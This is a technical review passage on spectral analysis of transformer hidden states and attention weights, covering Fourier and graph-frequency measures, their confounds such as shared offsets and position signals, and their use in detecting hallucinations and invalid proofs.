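LLaMA-2 also rotates its keys by an angle that depends on position, and Kai and colleagues measured their main spectra before this step. The rotation moves energy between frequencies without changing the total, because it leaves the length of every vector unchanged. They report that the rotation filters out certain frequencies, but the energy at those frequencies has moved to others. Suppose a pair of key coordinates holds the same two numbers at every token. If the model turns the pair by a further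 $\theta$ radians at each token, the constant becomes a wave that repeats every $2\pi/\theta$ tokens. The fastest pair in LLaMA-2 turns by one radian per token, so its constant component becomes a wave about 6.3 tokens long. The low-frequency share of the keys therefore depends on whether one measures it before or after the rotation.

Newer models also have most of their energy at low frequencies. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving*, took Fourier transforms of the keys and values of Mistral v0.3-7B and Llama 3-8B on dialogues and on questions that require several documents. In every case the energy fell as frequency rose, and the lowest 20% of the spectrum held the vast majority of it. They didn't compare layers, so their result doesn't show that the concentration grows with depth. *Revisiting Multimodal KV Cache Compression* (2025),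 using the cosine transform, reports low-frequency concentration in the keys and values of a model that also processes images.

### Image tokens inside a language model

*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* reports a different trend with depth for image tokens. The study attached an image encoder to the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B in three ways. In the in-context design, image tokens enter alongside the text and pass through every layer. In the other two, each layer receives its own projection of the encoder's output, either through added attention blocks or through the keys and values of the model's existing attention blocks. In these two designs, image tokens never attend to one another inside the language model.

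The rise and late drop in relative high-frequency amplitude mentioned earlier occurred in the in-context design. In that design, the amplitude was also higher for charts and scanned documents than for ordinary photographs at nearly every layer. The other two designs had lower amplitudes and did not show this ordering by task. One fluctuated around a fairly stable level, and the other oscillated without a trend.

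The in-context tokens gained fast variation through most of the network. They are the only tokens that attend to each other, so they should have lost it from the start if attention steadily removed fast variation in every model. The comparison with RoBERTa is imperfect, though, because image tokens, unlike word embeddings, have already passed through the encoder's attention layers when they reach the language model.

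The paper interprets the drop in the last layers as the model consolidating fine detail into more abstract, global features. A simpler change would also produce this drop. If the last layers added the same large vector to every image token, the relative amplitude would fall even though all the fine detail remained.

### A shared offset

A vector common to all tokens puts energy in bin 0 without making neighbouring tokens any more alike than distant ones. For tokens of equal length, the amount is easy to calculate. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be token vectors of length 1, with average $\bar{x}$. Their total energy is $N$. The constant component repeats $\bar{x}$ at every token, so its energy is $N\|\bar{x}\|^2$, and its share of the total is

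$$\|\bar{x}\|^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_i \cdot x_j$$

For vectors of length 1, the product $x_i \cdot x_j$ is the cosine similarity of tokens $i$ and $j$. The constant component's share of the energy is therefore the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. If $s$ is the average without those self-pairings, the share is $s + (1-s)/N$, which is close to $s$ for a long text.

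The formula doesn't depend on token order. Suppose the tokens of a text alternate between the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). Both vectors have the same length and their average is (3, 0), so the constant component has 90% of the energy, even though the second channel alternates at the highest possible frequency and hasn't been smoothed at all.

The other bins do depend on order. Let $r(d)$ be the average cosine similarity of tokens $d$ places apart, with the ends of the sequence joined. The share of energy in Fourier bin $k$ is then

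$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=0}^{N-1} r(d)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k d}{N}\right)$$

If tokens are equally similar at every distance, bin 0 is tall and all the other bins have the same height. The non-zero bins slope only if similarity changes with distance. A spectrum that slopes downward outside bin 0 can therefore fairly be described as "locally correlated", but the height of bin 0 is not evidence of local correlation.

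The table gives the expected energy shares for five artificial signals of 512 tokens. The lowest fifth of the spectrum is bins 0 to 50 and their mirror bins.

| Signal | Bin 0 | Rest of lowest fifth | All higher bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tokens | 0.2% | 19.5% | 80.3% |
| Shared offset, average similarity 0.9 | 90.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| The same, with one token 50 times as long | 15.4% | 16.6% | 68.0% |
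| Moving average of 64 unrelated vectors | 12.5% | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| One value for 256 tokens, then zeros | 50.0% | 49.6% | 0.4% |

If a shared offset gives the vectors an average similarity of 0.9, the lowest fifth of the spectrum holds 92% of the energy even without any slow variation. Li, Liu and colleagues found that the lowest 20% holds the vast majority of the energy, which is compatible with keys and values that vary slowly along the text, but also with keys and values that only have a large average. An average similarity of 0.9 is plausible, since Wi and colleagues measured nearly that much in the deepest layers of DeiT-S, an image model.

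Attention can create a shared offset by giving every token nearly the same average. A feed-forward layer can also create one without mixing tokens, since in many models it adds the same learned bias vector to every token. We therefore can't tell which of the two caused a rise in bin 0 from the rise alone.

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, divide hidden states in a way that separates the possible sources further. For token $t$ of text $c$ at a given layer, they write

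$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over the tokens of text $c$, minus $\mu$, and the residual is what remains. Over the tokens of any one text, the position parts sum to zero, and so do the residuals. Bin 0 therefore contains exactly $\mu + \mathrm{ctx}_c$, and the position part and the residual make up all the other bins.

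The context part differs from text to text and clusters by subject. In GPT-2, context parts from a collection of web pages had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. Some of the energy in bin 0 may therefore reflect the text's subject.

The control for a shared offset is to subtract the average over tokens from each text before computing shares. Subtracting a single average over the whole collection isn't enough, because it removes $\mu$ and leaves the context part. (He and colleagues did try discarding the constant component, but as a way of shortening sequences.)

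### Position signals

Position signals can produce a slope outside bin 0 regardless of the text. GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa learn a vector for each position and add it to the word embedding at that position. If these vectors change gradually from one position to the next, they add low-frequency energy, which later layers can preserve or amplify.

Song and Zhong found such signals throughout GPT-2. They tabulated the cosine similarity between the position parts of each pair of positions, then applied a two-dimensional cosine transform to the table. The ten lowest frequencies in each direction held 99.7% of the table's energy.

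The size of the position part varies greatly between models. Song and Zhong compared the largest singular value of the position parts with that of the full hidden states, after subtracting $\mu$ from the latter. This measures size along the strongest direction only, so the ratios aren't shares of energy. Averaged over layers, they were:

| Model | How it encodes position | Relative size of position part |
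|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors added at the input | 0.76–0.84 |
| BERT | Learned vectors added at the input | 0.76–0.78 |
| BLOOM | Distance penalty on attention scores | 0.30–0.31 |
| Llama 2 | Rotation of queries and keys | 0.07–0.21 |

RoBERTa encodes position as BERT does, so position signals are a plausible cause of the tilt that He and colleagues found. If the first spectrum includes the position vectors, they might also explain its low-frequency spikes, since a signal made of a few slow waves has spikes at those waves' frequencies. BERT's position signals also include faster waves, though. On computer code, the ten lowest frequencies held only 70% of the energy in BERT's similarity table, compared with 99.5% in GPT-2's. In Llama 2, the position part is so small that it can hardly explain the tilt that Kai and colleagues found. The position part is also insignificant in the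 final layer of most of the models, so any concentration there needs another explanation.

Running a model on random tokens removes the text's meaning but keeps token positions. When Song and Zhong did this with BLOOM, the smooth pattern remained, with 96% of the energy of its similarity table in the ten lowest frequencies. The opposite control computes $\mathrm{pos}_t$ from many texts and subtracts it from each. This removes more than the learned position vectors, because the average also includes anything attention does in the same way at a given position in every text. For example, under a causal mask, later tokens average over a longer past.

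The smoothness of position signals seems to depend more on the training data than on the architecture. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers written out as digits, and its position signals were jagged, so attention layers don't always produce smooth ones. The ten lowest frequencies held only about half the energy, even though the longest inputs had just 33 tokens.

### Very long token vectors

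In many language models, the first token's hidden state vector is far longer than the others. One long vector of length $L$ among $N$ tokens adds about $L^2/N$ to the energy of every Fourier bin, which flattens the spectrum. In the table of artificial signals, making one token 50 times as long as the rest cuts the lowest fifth of frequencies' share of the energy from 92% to 32%, with the other 511 tokens unchanged.

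An oversized token can therefore hide energy concentration or create a false trend with depth. If a long vector appears in the middle layers and shrinks again near the end, the spectrum flattens and then suddenly concentrates. The image tokens in the in-context design followed a similar course, with relatively more energy at the highest frequency until the last layers. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* cites earlier work on image tokens that act as attention sinks, and such tokens often have very long vectors. Long vectors could therefore explain the pattern, but this is untested, and the explanation would still have to account for the consistent difference between documents and photographs. Recomputing the curves without the longest tokens would test it.

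A first token whose hidden state has a large norm flattens the Fourier spectrum but can tilt the cosine spectrum of the same hidden states toward low frequencies. The value of each cosine at the first token is near its peak at low frequencies and approaches zero at the highest. A spike at that token therefore puts 39% of its energy in the lowest fifth of the cosine transform's frequency bins and 82% in the lower half.

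This affects the spectra of Kai and colleagues less than their use of the cosine transform might suggest. LLaMA-2 rescales every token's vector to a standard size before computing keys and values, so a hidden state 50 times as long doesn't produce keys 50 times as long. RoBERTa normalizes after each residual addition, which limits the length of the hidden states themselves.

The control is to recompute the spectrum without the first token, or without whichever tokens have the largest norms. Song and Zhong drop the first token from all their measurements. The analyst has to remove these tokens before subtracting the average. Suppose one of 512 tokens has the value 5,120 in some channel and the others have 0. The average is 10, so subtracting it leaves −10 at each of the other tokens. If the analyst drops the large token only afterwards, the remaining 511 share an offset of −10 that the subtraction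 created.

### Variation in the text

Kai and colleagues argue that energy concentrates at low frequencies because neighbouring tokens in a text have similar meanings, so their vectors vary smoothly. Their own measurements count against the simplest form of this argument, in which the word vectors are already smooth. The first layer processes the same articles but has no strong low-frequency bias, so later layers must compute the smoothness.

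Deeper layers might concentrate energy at low frequencies by recording what the surrounding text is about. In an article that moves from an election to its effect on share prices, each token could acquire a component for the current subject, which changes only once or twice in several hundred tokens. Attention would carry this information to each token without necessarily smoothing out the differences between tokens.

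The share of high-frequency energy can fall without any loss of high-frequency information. For example, a channel with the values (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) contains only the fastest wave and has 8 units of energy. Adding a subject signal of (2, 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, −2, −2) adds 32 units, none of them in the fastest bin. The fast wave's share falls from 100% to 20%, but it still has 8 units of energy and contributes the same differences between neighbouring values.

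A model's spectrum can change with its input, even when its weights stay the same. Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, gave Llama-3.2-3B sequences of three-digit numbers separated by commas. Some sequences repeated one number, some cycled through 2 to 64 values, and some were chaotic. They excluded the start-of-text token, applied the cosine transform along the sequence and averaged over layers. The chaotic sequences generally had a larger share of energy in the upper half of the frequency bins than the simple ones did. Sequences that alternated between two numbers had a larger share than those with longer cycles, at every length tested. That last result depends partly on where the bins are divided, because two alternating numbers and their commas repeat every four tokens, and a wave of that length lies right at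 the boundary between the halves.

Bao and colleagues tested whether the order of the text matters by shuffling the numbers in the input and leaving the commas in place. Most of the difference between simple and complex sequences disappeared. They used graph frequency in this test instead of frequency along the text.

Shuffling all the tokens in ordinary prose would remove changes of subject, but it would also destroy grammar and phrases. Shuffling whole sentences would be more selective, because it breaks up long stretches on one subject but leaves each sentence intact. Both methods keep the same words, so much of the text's average context vector should remain in bin 0. Shuffled text is also unlike anything in training, so the model's attention patterns may differ, and any such difference would contribute to the change in the spectrum.

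Shuffling the hidden states after the model has computed them leaves the constant component unchanged and gives all other Fourier bins equal energy on average. The difference between the original spectrum and this shuffled baseline is the part that depends on token order, whatever its cause.

### The transform, the window and the average

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAEDKV*, suspect that the cosine transform's mirrored extension exaggerates low frequencies, so they use the Fourier transform instead. The Fourier transform did give more high-frequency energy than the cosine transform for the rising channel (1, 2, 3, 4), but the extra energy in that example was an artefact of the Fourier transform.

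The choice of transform doesn't explain the concentration. He et al. used the Fourier transform for RoBERTa's spectra, as Li, Liu et al. did for Mistral and Llama 3. Computing both transforms on the same hidden states would show how much of the tilt depends on how each transform treats the ends of the signal.

The text window can itself introduce slow variation. If a window contains the end of one article and the beginning of another, any channel that reflects the subject has a step at the boundary, and most of a step's energy lies in the slowest waves. Padding has a similar effect. If a text fills half of a 512-token window and zeros fill the rest, a channel that is constant over the text has half its energy outside bin 0, with 40% of the total in bin 1 and its mirror bin. Padding tokens in a real model needn't be zero, but they also form a step if they are alike and differ from the text.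 Using full windows from single documents avoids both problems.

Some analysts taper a signal toward zero at both ends to avoid the jump where the Fourier transform joins them. They should subtract the average first, because otherwise a common taper, the Hann window, moves a third of the constant component's remaining energy into bin 1 and its mirror. When texts differ in length, their spectra should be compared by period instead of bin number, because bin 5 has a period of 20 tokens in a 100-token text and 100 tokens in a 500-token text.

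Averaging over channels can change how concentrated the energy appears. If 768 channels all have a magnitude of 1 in every bin, except that eight of them have a magnitude of 100 in bin 0, the average magnitude in bin 0 is only about twice that of the other bins, but the average energy is about 105 times theirs. He and colleagues plot average magnitudes, so their curves are a poor guide to shares of energy. Averaging over many texts also hides differences between them, since spikes at different frequencies in different texts can add up to a smooth curve.

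The scale of the hidden states can also change with depth. Song and Zhong found that their average length grows more than a hundredfold through GPT-2, so the total energy, which scales with the square of length, grows more than ten-thousandfold. In a model like that, the energy in every frequency bin may rise. We therefore need each bin's share of the total to tell whether energy has moved toward low frequencies, and the absolute values to tell whether the fast variation has weakened.

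### Attention and the untrained model

Attention remains a plausible cause of the slope, and there is direct evidence that it can produce one. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that alternate between layers where each token attends to all earlier tokens and layers where it attends only to a window of recent ones. It measures the average cosine similarity between tokens at each distance. It calls the similarity at a distance of 4,096 tokens the "floor", and the amount by which the similarity of adjacent tokens exceeds the floor the "recency gap". The floor corresponds roughly to a shared offset and the gap to the slope outside bin 0, so these measures separate the two without a Fourier transform.

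A window makes the outputs at neighbouring positions similar because they average over nearly the same tokens. In an untrained model, the attention weights are close to uniform. With a window of 64, the outputs at two adjacent positions share 63 of their 64 terms. If the terms are unrelated and equally long, the similarity at distance $d$ is $1 - d/64$, reaching zero when the windows no longer overlap. The moving average in the table of artificial signals is an example of this case. Nearly 86% of its energy is in the lowest fifth of the spectrum outside bin 0, although its inputs are pure noise.

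With uniform attention to all earlier tokens, by contrast, the output changes more and more slowly along a text. At position 1,000, its similarity to the output ten places earlier is about 0.995. Tokens this far into a text become almost identical at all moderate distances, which raises the constant component much more than it adds a visible slope. Dawes and colleagues confirmed this difference in the first attention layer of untrained models. Similarity fell with distance in the same way throughout the text when attention was limited to a window, but with full attention the decline faded as the text grew longer.

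The recency gap was larger in the trained models, which had up to 350 million parameters, than before training, and smaller windows widened it further. The gap also appeared on random tokens, so neither training nor meaningful text is necessary for it.

RoBERTa and LLaMA-2 have full attention in every layer, so this result doesn't transfer to them directly. An untrained RoBERTa, with nearly uniform weights and no causal mask, would give every token almost the same average, which raises bin 0 but doesn't change the shape of the rest of the spectrum. The slope in the trained RoBERTa must therefore come from something that training adds, such as heads that attend mostly to nearby tokens, position signals or information about the subject of the text. The low-pass theorem can't distinguish among these causes because it predicts only that the constant component survives. Neither He and colleagues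 nor Kai and colleagues report results for an untrained model or shuffled text, so their spectra are consistent with smoothing by attention but don't rule out other causes.

Recording the spectrum before and after each attention block, as Park and Kim did for image models, would show where the change occurs but wouldn't fully explain it. Attention's output can vary slowly either because the weights average over neighbours or because the inputs already vary slowly. To separate these two causes, one could save the attention matrices that a trained model computes on real text and apply them to random vectors instead of the true values. Random vectors have a flat spectrum, so any tilt in the result would come from the attention weights alone.

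## Frequency measured on the attention graph and across layers

Spectra computed along the text treat adjacent tokens as neighbours. But attention can link tokens hundreds of places apart, so two distant tokens may exchange more information than two adjacent ones. Some researchers therefore measure frequency on a graph whose links are the attention weights. Others measure how a single token's hidden state varies from layer to layer. High frequency means large differences between strongly linked tokens in the first case and fast change across layers in the second, rather than fast variation along the text.

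### Waves on a graph

Shuman, Narang and colleagues (2012), in *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs*, set out the general method for data on networks, such as readings from scattered sensors. In a transformer, the nodes of the graph are the tokens, and each channel of the hidden states gives every node a value. (Graph-filter attention uses the same picture to change a model. Here it only serves to measure one.)

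The construction starts from a layer's attention matrix $A$. Token 5 may attend strongly to token 2 while token 2 gives nothing back, but the method needs links without a direction, so it averages the two weights:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A + A^T\right)$$

A layer with many heads has many such matrices, and the usual choice is to average them too. The next step adds up each row of $W$ to get the total weight of each token's links, and places these totals on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$. For any channel $x$,

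$$x^T L x = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

This extends the sum of squared jumps introduced at the start of the report to every pair of tokens, weighting each squared jump by the strength of the link between the two tokens. The sum is small when strongly linked tokens have similar values, which is what "smooth" means on a graph.

The eigenvectors of $L$ replace the sine waves. Each one is a pattern over the tokens, and its eigenvalue is its graph frequency. The constant pattern has frequency 0, and patterns with higher frequencies change more across strong links. Projecting a channel onto these eigenvectors gives its graph spectrum, and the energies again add up to the total because the eigenvectors are perpendicular. Frequency along the text is the special case in which every token links equally to its two neighbours in a ring and to nothing else. $L$ is then a multiple of Strang's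 second-difference matrix, and its eigenvectors are the ordinary Fourier waves.

Take the channel (3, 1, 3, 1) again, with the attention weights from the earlier ring of four tokens: 0.4 on the token itself, 0.4 on the token two places away and 0.1 on each neighbour. Tokens 1 and 3 mostly attend to each other, and so do tokens 2 and 4. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), the fastest wave along the text, has a graph frequency of 0.4, while both slow waves have a graph frequency of 1. The order has reversed:

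| Channel | Squared jumps along the text | Variation on the graph | Energy in upper half, cosine | Energy in upper half, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 3, 1) | 16 | 1.6 | 17% | 0% |
| (3, 3, 1, 1) | 8 | 4 | 3% | 20% |

If the weights between neighbours were zero, (3, 1, 3, 1) would have no variation on the graph, since no link would join a 3 to a 1. *Learning Laplacian Matrix in Smooth Graph Signal Representations* (2014) illustrates the same dependence on the graph with a set of values that is smooth on only one of three possible graphs.

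### The three measures

The last column of the table is the high-frequency energy ratio. This is the share of the hidden states' energy, summed over channels, that lies in the higher-frequency half of the graph patterns.

Spectral entropy measures how widely the energy spreads across patterns. It is $-\sum_m p_m \ln p_m$, where $p_m$ is the share of energy in pattern $m$. The exponent in the formula for effective rank has the same form, and $e$ raised to the spectral entropy is likewise an effective number of patterns. The channel (3, 1, 3, 1) has 80% of its energy in the constant pattern and 20% in one other, so its entropy is 0.50 and its effective number of patterns is 1.65.

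The Fiedler value, here 0.4, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. It is zero if the graph splits into groups with no links between them and small if only weak links join the groups. Unlike the other two measures, it is computed from the attention weights alone, so the hidden states affect it only through those weights.

The energy ratio and the entropy both include the constant component, so a shared offset distorts them as it does spectra computed along the text.

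Shuman and colleagues note that a graph's eigenvectors aren't always unique, and ties between eigenvalues leave the choice open. In the four-token graph, the two slow waves share a frequency of 1 and could be replaced by any two perpendicular mixtures of them. The effective number of patterns for (3, 3, 1, 1) can therefore be anything from 1.65 to 1.90, depending on which pair the software returns. If every token attends equally to all tokens, all non-constant patterns have the same frequency, and the line between the lower and upper halves is arbitrary. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained model, but near-ties make the result sensitive to small changes in the weights.

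### Number sequences of increasing complexity

Bao and colleagues applied the three measures to the number sequences described earlier. The ten families are the constant, the six cycles, two chaotic sequences and one coordinate of the Lorenz system, which is also chaotic. The cycles and the other two chaotic families all come from the logistic map, $x_{t+1} = r x_t(1-x_t)$, with different settings of $r$, so the behaviour changes while the form of the rule stays fixed. They measured 20 sequences per family at lengths from 100 to 2,000 tokens, paired each layer's attention with the hidden states entering that layer, and averaged the results over layers.

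In Llama-3.2-3B, with enough context, the energy ratio ranked the families by complexity. As the text grew, the ratio fell most for constant and short-cycle sequences, fell less for long cycles, and stayed comparatively high for chaotic sequences. The effective number of patterns gave much the same order, growing slowly for simple inputs and faster for complex ones.

The Fiedler value, adjusted for the total weight of each token's links, mainly separated the chaotic families, whose attention graphs were less connected, from the rest. The values for cycles of 32 and 64 numbers at first fell along with those for the chaotic sequences, then began to rise at 300 and 400 tokens respectively. A cycle of 64 numbers takes 128 tokens to complete, counting the commas, and until then there is no sign in the text that it will repeat. In the final layer's graph for a 64-number cycle, the only tight cluster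 of tokens lay roughly within those first 128. Chaotic sequences formed such clusters throughout, each mostly covering one stretch of the text.

The model's error in predicting the next number was less informative than the graph measures. Several of the simpler families had nearly the same error but different graph measures.

The ordering also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and SmolLM3. It was less sharp in Llama-3.2-1B and in instruction-tuned versions of the models.

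When computed with the cosine transform along the text, which ignores attention, the energy ratio and entropy showed the same broad trends as on the graph but separated the families less. The two methods differed most clearly on the two-value cycle, whose energy ratio was higher than those of the longer cycles along the text but not on the graph. This is what the four-token example would suggest if tokens attend to their counterparts in earlier cycles. When the tokens were coloured by hidden state, the commas in this input split into two groups matching the two alternating numbers, so the model gave identical commas different hidden states depending on their place in the cycle.

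Most of the ordering is already present in the hidden states without any graph, and attention sharpens it. Some of the ordering may come from the constant component, since the tokens in a sequence that repeats one number probably differ little. Repeating the measurement after subtracting each text's average would show how much.

Ordinary text and code had higher energy ratios, less connected graphs and far more effective patterns than any of the number sequences. Bao and colleagues don't rank languages or types of text by these measures, and the gap between ordinary text and a chaotic number sequence could have many causes, including vocabulary and formatting.

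They also removed single layers from Llama-3.2-3B to test whether the measures track how much the model's predictions depend on a layer. Apart from the first two layers, removing layers 14 and 15 hurt predictions of chaotic sequences most, and the energy ratio had a local peak at layer 15. Later layers also had high entropy, but removing them did less damage. Removing a layer removes everything it does, so this is only weak evidence that high graph frequencies matter.

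### Detecting false statements and invalid proofs

Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used the same measures to look for false statements. In three small models of the GPT-2 family, the final-layer energy ratio was 0.12 to 0.14 for true statements and 0.20 to 0.22 for contradictions such as "Five is smaller than three." However, the comparison included only three contradictions, and the energy ratio and entropy of ordinary factual errors were mostly within the range for true statements.

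For ordinary errors, the more promising indicator was the Fiedler value, which rose slightly, for example from 0.77 to 0.81 in GPT-2. A detector based on it classified 88.75% of 80 statements correctly, against 75% for one based on perplexity. Fifty of the 80 were true, so calling everything true would have scored 62.5%. Noël tuned the detector's threshold separately for each subject area, which could explain part of its advantage on such a small set. In three newer models, the Fiedler value instead fell for false statements, from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a detector that treats high values as suspicious would fail on those models.

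In a later and much larger study, *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) fed 454 formal proofs to seven language models and tried to separate valid from invalid proofs with a single measure at a single layer. Valid proofs tended to have lower energy ratios. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 30, the ratio averaged 0.170 for valid proofs and 0.333 for invalid ones, a difference of three standard deviations.

The accuracy depends on how one chooses the threshold:

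| Choice of threshold | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Tuned on all the data | 85.9–95.6% |
| Nested cross-validation (measure, layer and threshold chosen without the test proofs) | 82.8–85.9% |
| One held-out test set | 73.6–83.5% |
| Always answering "invalid" | about 57% |

The labels are a more serious problem. The data originally comprised 154 valid proofs written by people and 300 failed attempts by models. Noël then examined cases where the method called a proof valid but the proof checker Lean had rejected it, and relabelled between 33 and 51 of them per model as valid. Some of these corrections are plainly right, such as a proof that 2003 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11, which had failed only because Lean ran out of time. But correcting labels only where they disagree with the method is bound to favour it. For Llama-3.1-8B, Noël changed 39 labels, and counting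 those as errors would lower the tuned accuracy from 94.1% to about 85.5%. Noël's own audit of 51 relabelled proofs also classed seven as incomplete attempts in which the model admits failure.

Authorship is a second confound, because people wrote all the originally valid proofs and models wrote all the invalid ones. Noël addressed this by damaging 40 of the human proofs, deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas. The energy ratio in the final layer of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.331 to 0.378, about 1.1 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the ratio responds to something besides authorship, though the effect is far smaller than in the main comparison. In a test with 16 sound and 16 unsound proofs, all written by models, only the Fiedler value separated the two groups.

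The measure also helped choose among attempts. When Llama-3.1-8B generated 16 proofs per problem, picking the proof with the lowest energy ratio solved 34.2% of problems, compared with 29.8% for picking the one with the highest probability under the model and 22.4% for picking at random. The signal was much weaker on informal solutions to mathematics problems, with 68.4% accuracy on a balanced set of 106.

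Noël also defines smoothness as 1 minus the ratio of the variation on the graph to its largest possible value, so it must lie between 0 and 1. But the paper lists averages of 1.012 for invalid proofs in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.144 in Phi-3.5-mini, the model where smoothness gives the largest effect in the study. The actual calculation must therefore differ from the one described.

The paper's detailed results contradict Noël's further claim that the direction of the effects is consistent across models. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs have lower entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 but higher entropy at layer 27. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports higher entropy when a model makes faulty tool calls, whereas in the proof study high entropy is supposed to indicate validity. These measures can detect differences between two sets of texts, but a high or low value has no fixed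 meaning.

### What the graph construction loses

Averaging $A$ with its transpose treats each link as if information flowed both ways, although in a left-to-right model it flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Someone who knew the token order could still recover the original weights from the average, but the eigenvectors are computed without using that order.

In the four-token example, whose weights were already symmetric, one pass of attention multiplies each pattern by exactly 1 minus its graph frequency, so a low graph frequency means attention preserves the pattern. This does not hold in general. Suppose all 512 tokens of a text attend only to the first. One pass then erases all variation between them, but the graph has 510 patterns with frequency 0.5 and one with frequency 256.

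That last pattern contrasts the first token with all the others, so a very long first-token vector can dominate the energy measurement. If that vector is 50 times as long as the others, about 83% of the energy is in the highest graph frequency. Bao and colleagues exclude the start-of-text token and rescale the remaining weights, which reduces this risk, but Noël's published algorithm doesn't include this step.

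*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) examined an earlier detector that used the eigenvalues of a directed Laplacian, which keeps the direction of attention. Under a causal mask this matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each one equals the average attention a token receives from its own position onward, minus its attention to itself. The eigenvalues therefore measure how strongly each token acts as an attention sink, rather than a spectral property of the whole graph.

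Averaging over heads loses information as well. If one head links tokens 1 and 3 and another links tokens 1 and 2, the channel (3, 1, 3, 1) is smooth for the first head and rough for the second, and the averaged graph describes neither. Noël compared averaging methods on Llama-3.1-8B and reports 94.1% accuracy with heads weighted by their total attention, 93.6% with equal weights and 91.4% with a single head. The first two should be identical, because each row of an attention matrix sums to one, so every head has the same total.

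The hardest drawback to avoid is that every layer and every input has its own set of graph patterns. Graph pattern 5 is a different arrangement of tokens each time, whereas Fourier bin 5 is the same wave in every layer of every model. When attention is spread over adjacent tokens, the channel (3, 1, 3, 1) has an energy ratio of 20% instead of 0%, even though the channel itself is unchanged. A rise in the ratio from one layer to the next may therefore come from the hidden states, from the attention weights or from both. Measuring both layers' hidden states on one fixed graph would separate the two effects. Comparisons between models are even less reliable. When Noël applied the threshold from Llama-3.1-8B to three other models, accuracy fell to between 48.9% and 52.4%.

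This measure is also somewhat circular, because a layer computes its attention weights from the hidden states being measured. If a head links tokens because their vectors are similar, those vectors will be smooth on the head's graph almost by construction.

### One token followed through the layers

*LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how each channel of a single token, preferably the last one in the model's answer, changes from the bottom of the network to the top. Its detector, HSAD, records each channel at four points per layer: the output of attention, the sum after the first residual connection, the output of the feed-forward network, and the layer's final output. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each of its 4,096 channels becomes a signal of 128 values.

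A Fourier transform then splits each signal into frequency components over depth. For each channel, HSAD discards the constant component and keeps only the strongest of the rest. The resulting 4,096 numbers are the input to a small neural network trained on answers labelled as correct or hallucinated. An answer counts as hallucinated if its measured similarity to a reference answer is below a threshold.

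The results are in AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is guessing:

| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B, HSAD | Best other method | Qwen-2.5-7B, HSAD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81.5 | 71.4 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| TriviaQA | 86.7 | 80.2 | 92.1 | 73.4 |
| SciQ | 85.5 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 76.6 |
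| NQ Open | 80.7 | 62.7 | 88.3 | 65.7 |

HSAD outperforms the rival methods in every comparison, often by a wide margin. But it learns from labelled answers, while many of the rivals, such as perplexity or asking the model how sure it is, use no labels. The natural comparison would be a classifier trained with the same labels on the token's hidden state in one layer, or on all 128 readings without a transform. Li, Tu and colleagues did replace the Fourier step with each channel's largest value, which worked less well, but a maximum discards so much information that this result doesn't show that frequency helps.

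The way HSAD builds its signal also creates oscillations. Two of the four readings are running totals, and the other two are the corrections that attention and the feed-forward network add to them. If the corrections are small, a channel's values alternate across the network, roughly 0, 5, 0, 5. This is the highest frequency the signal can contain, and it appears even when the token's hidden state barely changes. The strongest frequency component may then mostly reflect how large the channel's values are, which a simple classifier could read directly. Computing the spectrum from the layer outputs alone would avoid this.

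HSAD can't measure smoothing across tokens, because its signal is computed over layers for each token separately. Suppose one channel holds (3, 1, 3, 1) over four tokens in every layer. The values alternate as fast as possible from token to token, but each token's signal is constant. If all four tokens instead hold 3 in odd layers and 1 in even layers, each signal oscillates at the highest frequency, even though the tokens are identical within every layer. The low-pass theorem concerns only variation across tokens.

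### Spectra of the attention weights themselves

Other papers analyze the frequencies of attention weights rather than hidden states. *Beyond Position* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) treats the weights a head assigns to the tokens as a signal along the text. In the language model Pythia-12B, the lowest quarter of the frequency range held 60–80% of the power and the highest quarter held 5–15%. Low frequencies became less dominant with depth, the opposite of the trend in hidden states.

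The two trends don't conflict. A head that spreads its attention evenly has weights with all their energy in bin 0, the zero-frequency bin, while one that attends to a single token has a spike, whose spectrum is flat. The low-frequency share of the weights' energy therefore falls if deeper heads attend more selectively. A spike has the same flat spectrum wherever it is, but its position changes the effect on the hidden states. For example, a head leaves the token-to-token spectrum of its input unchanged if every token attends only to itself, but its output is constant across tokens if every token attends only to the first.

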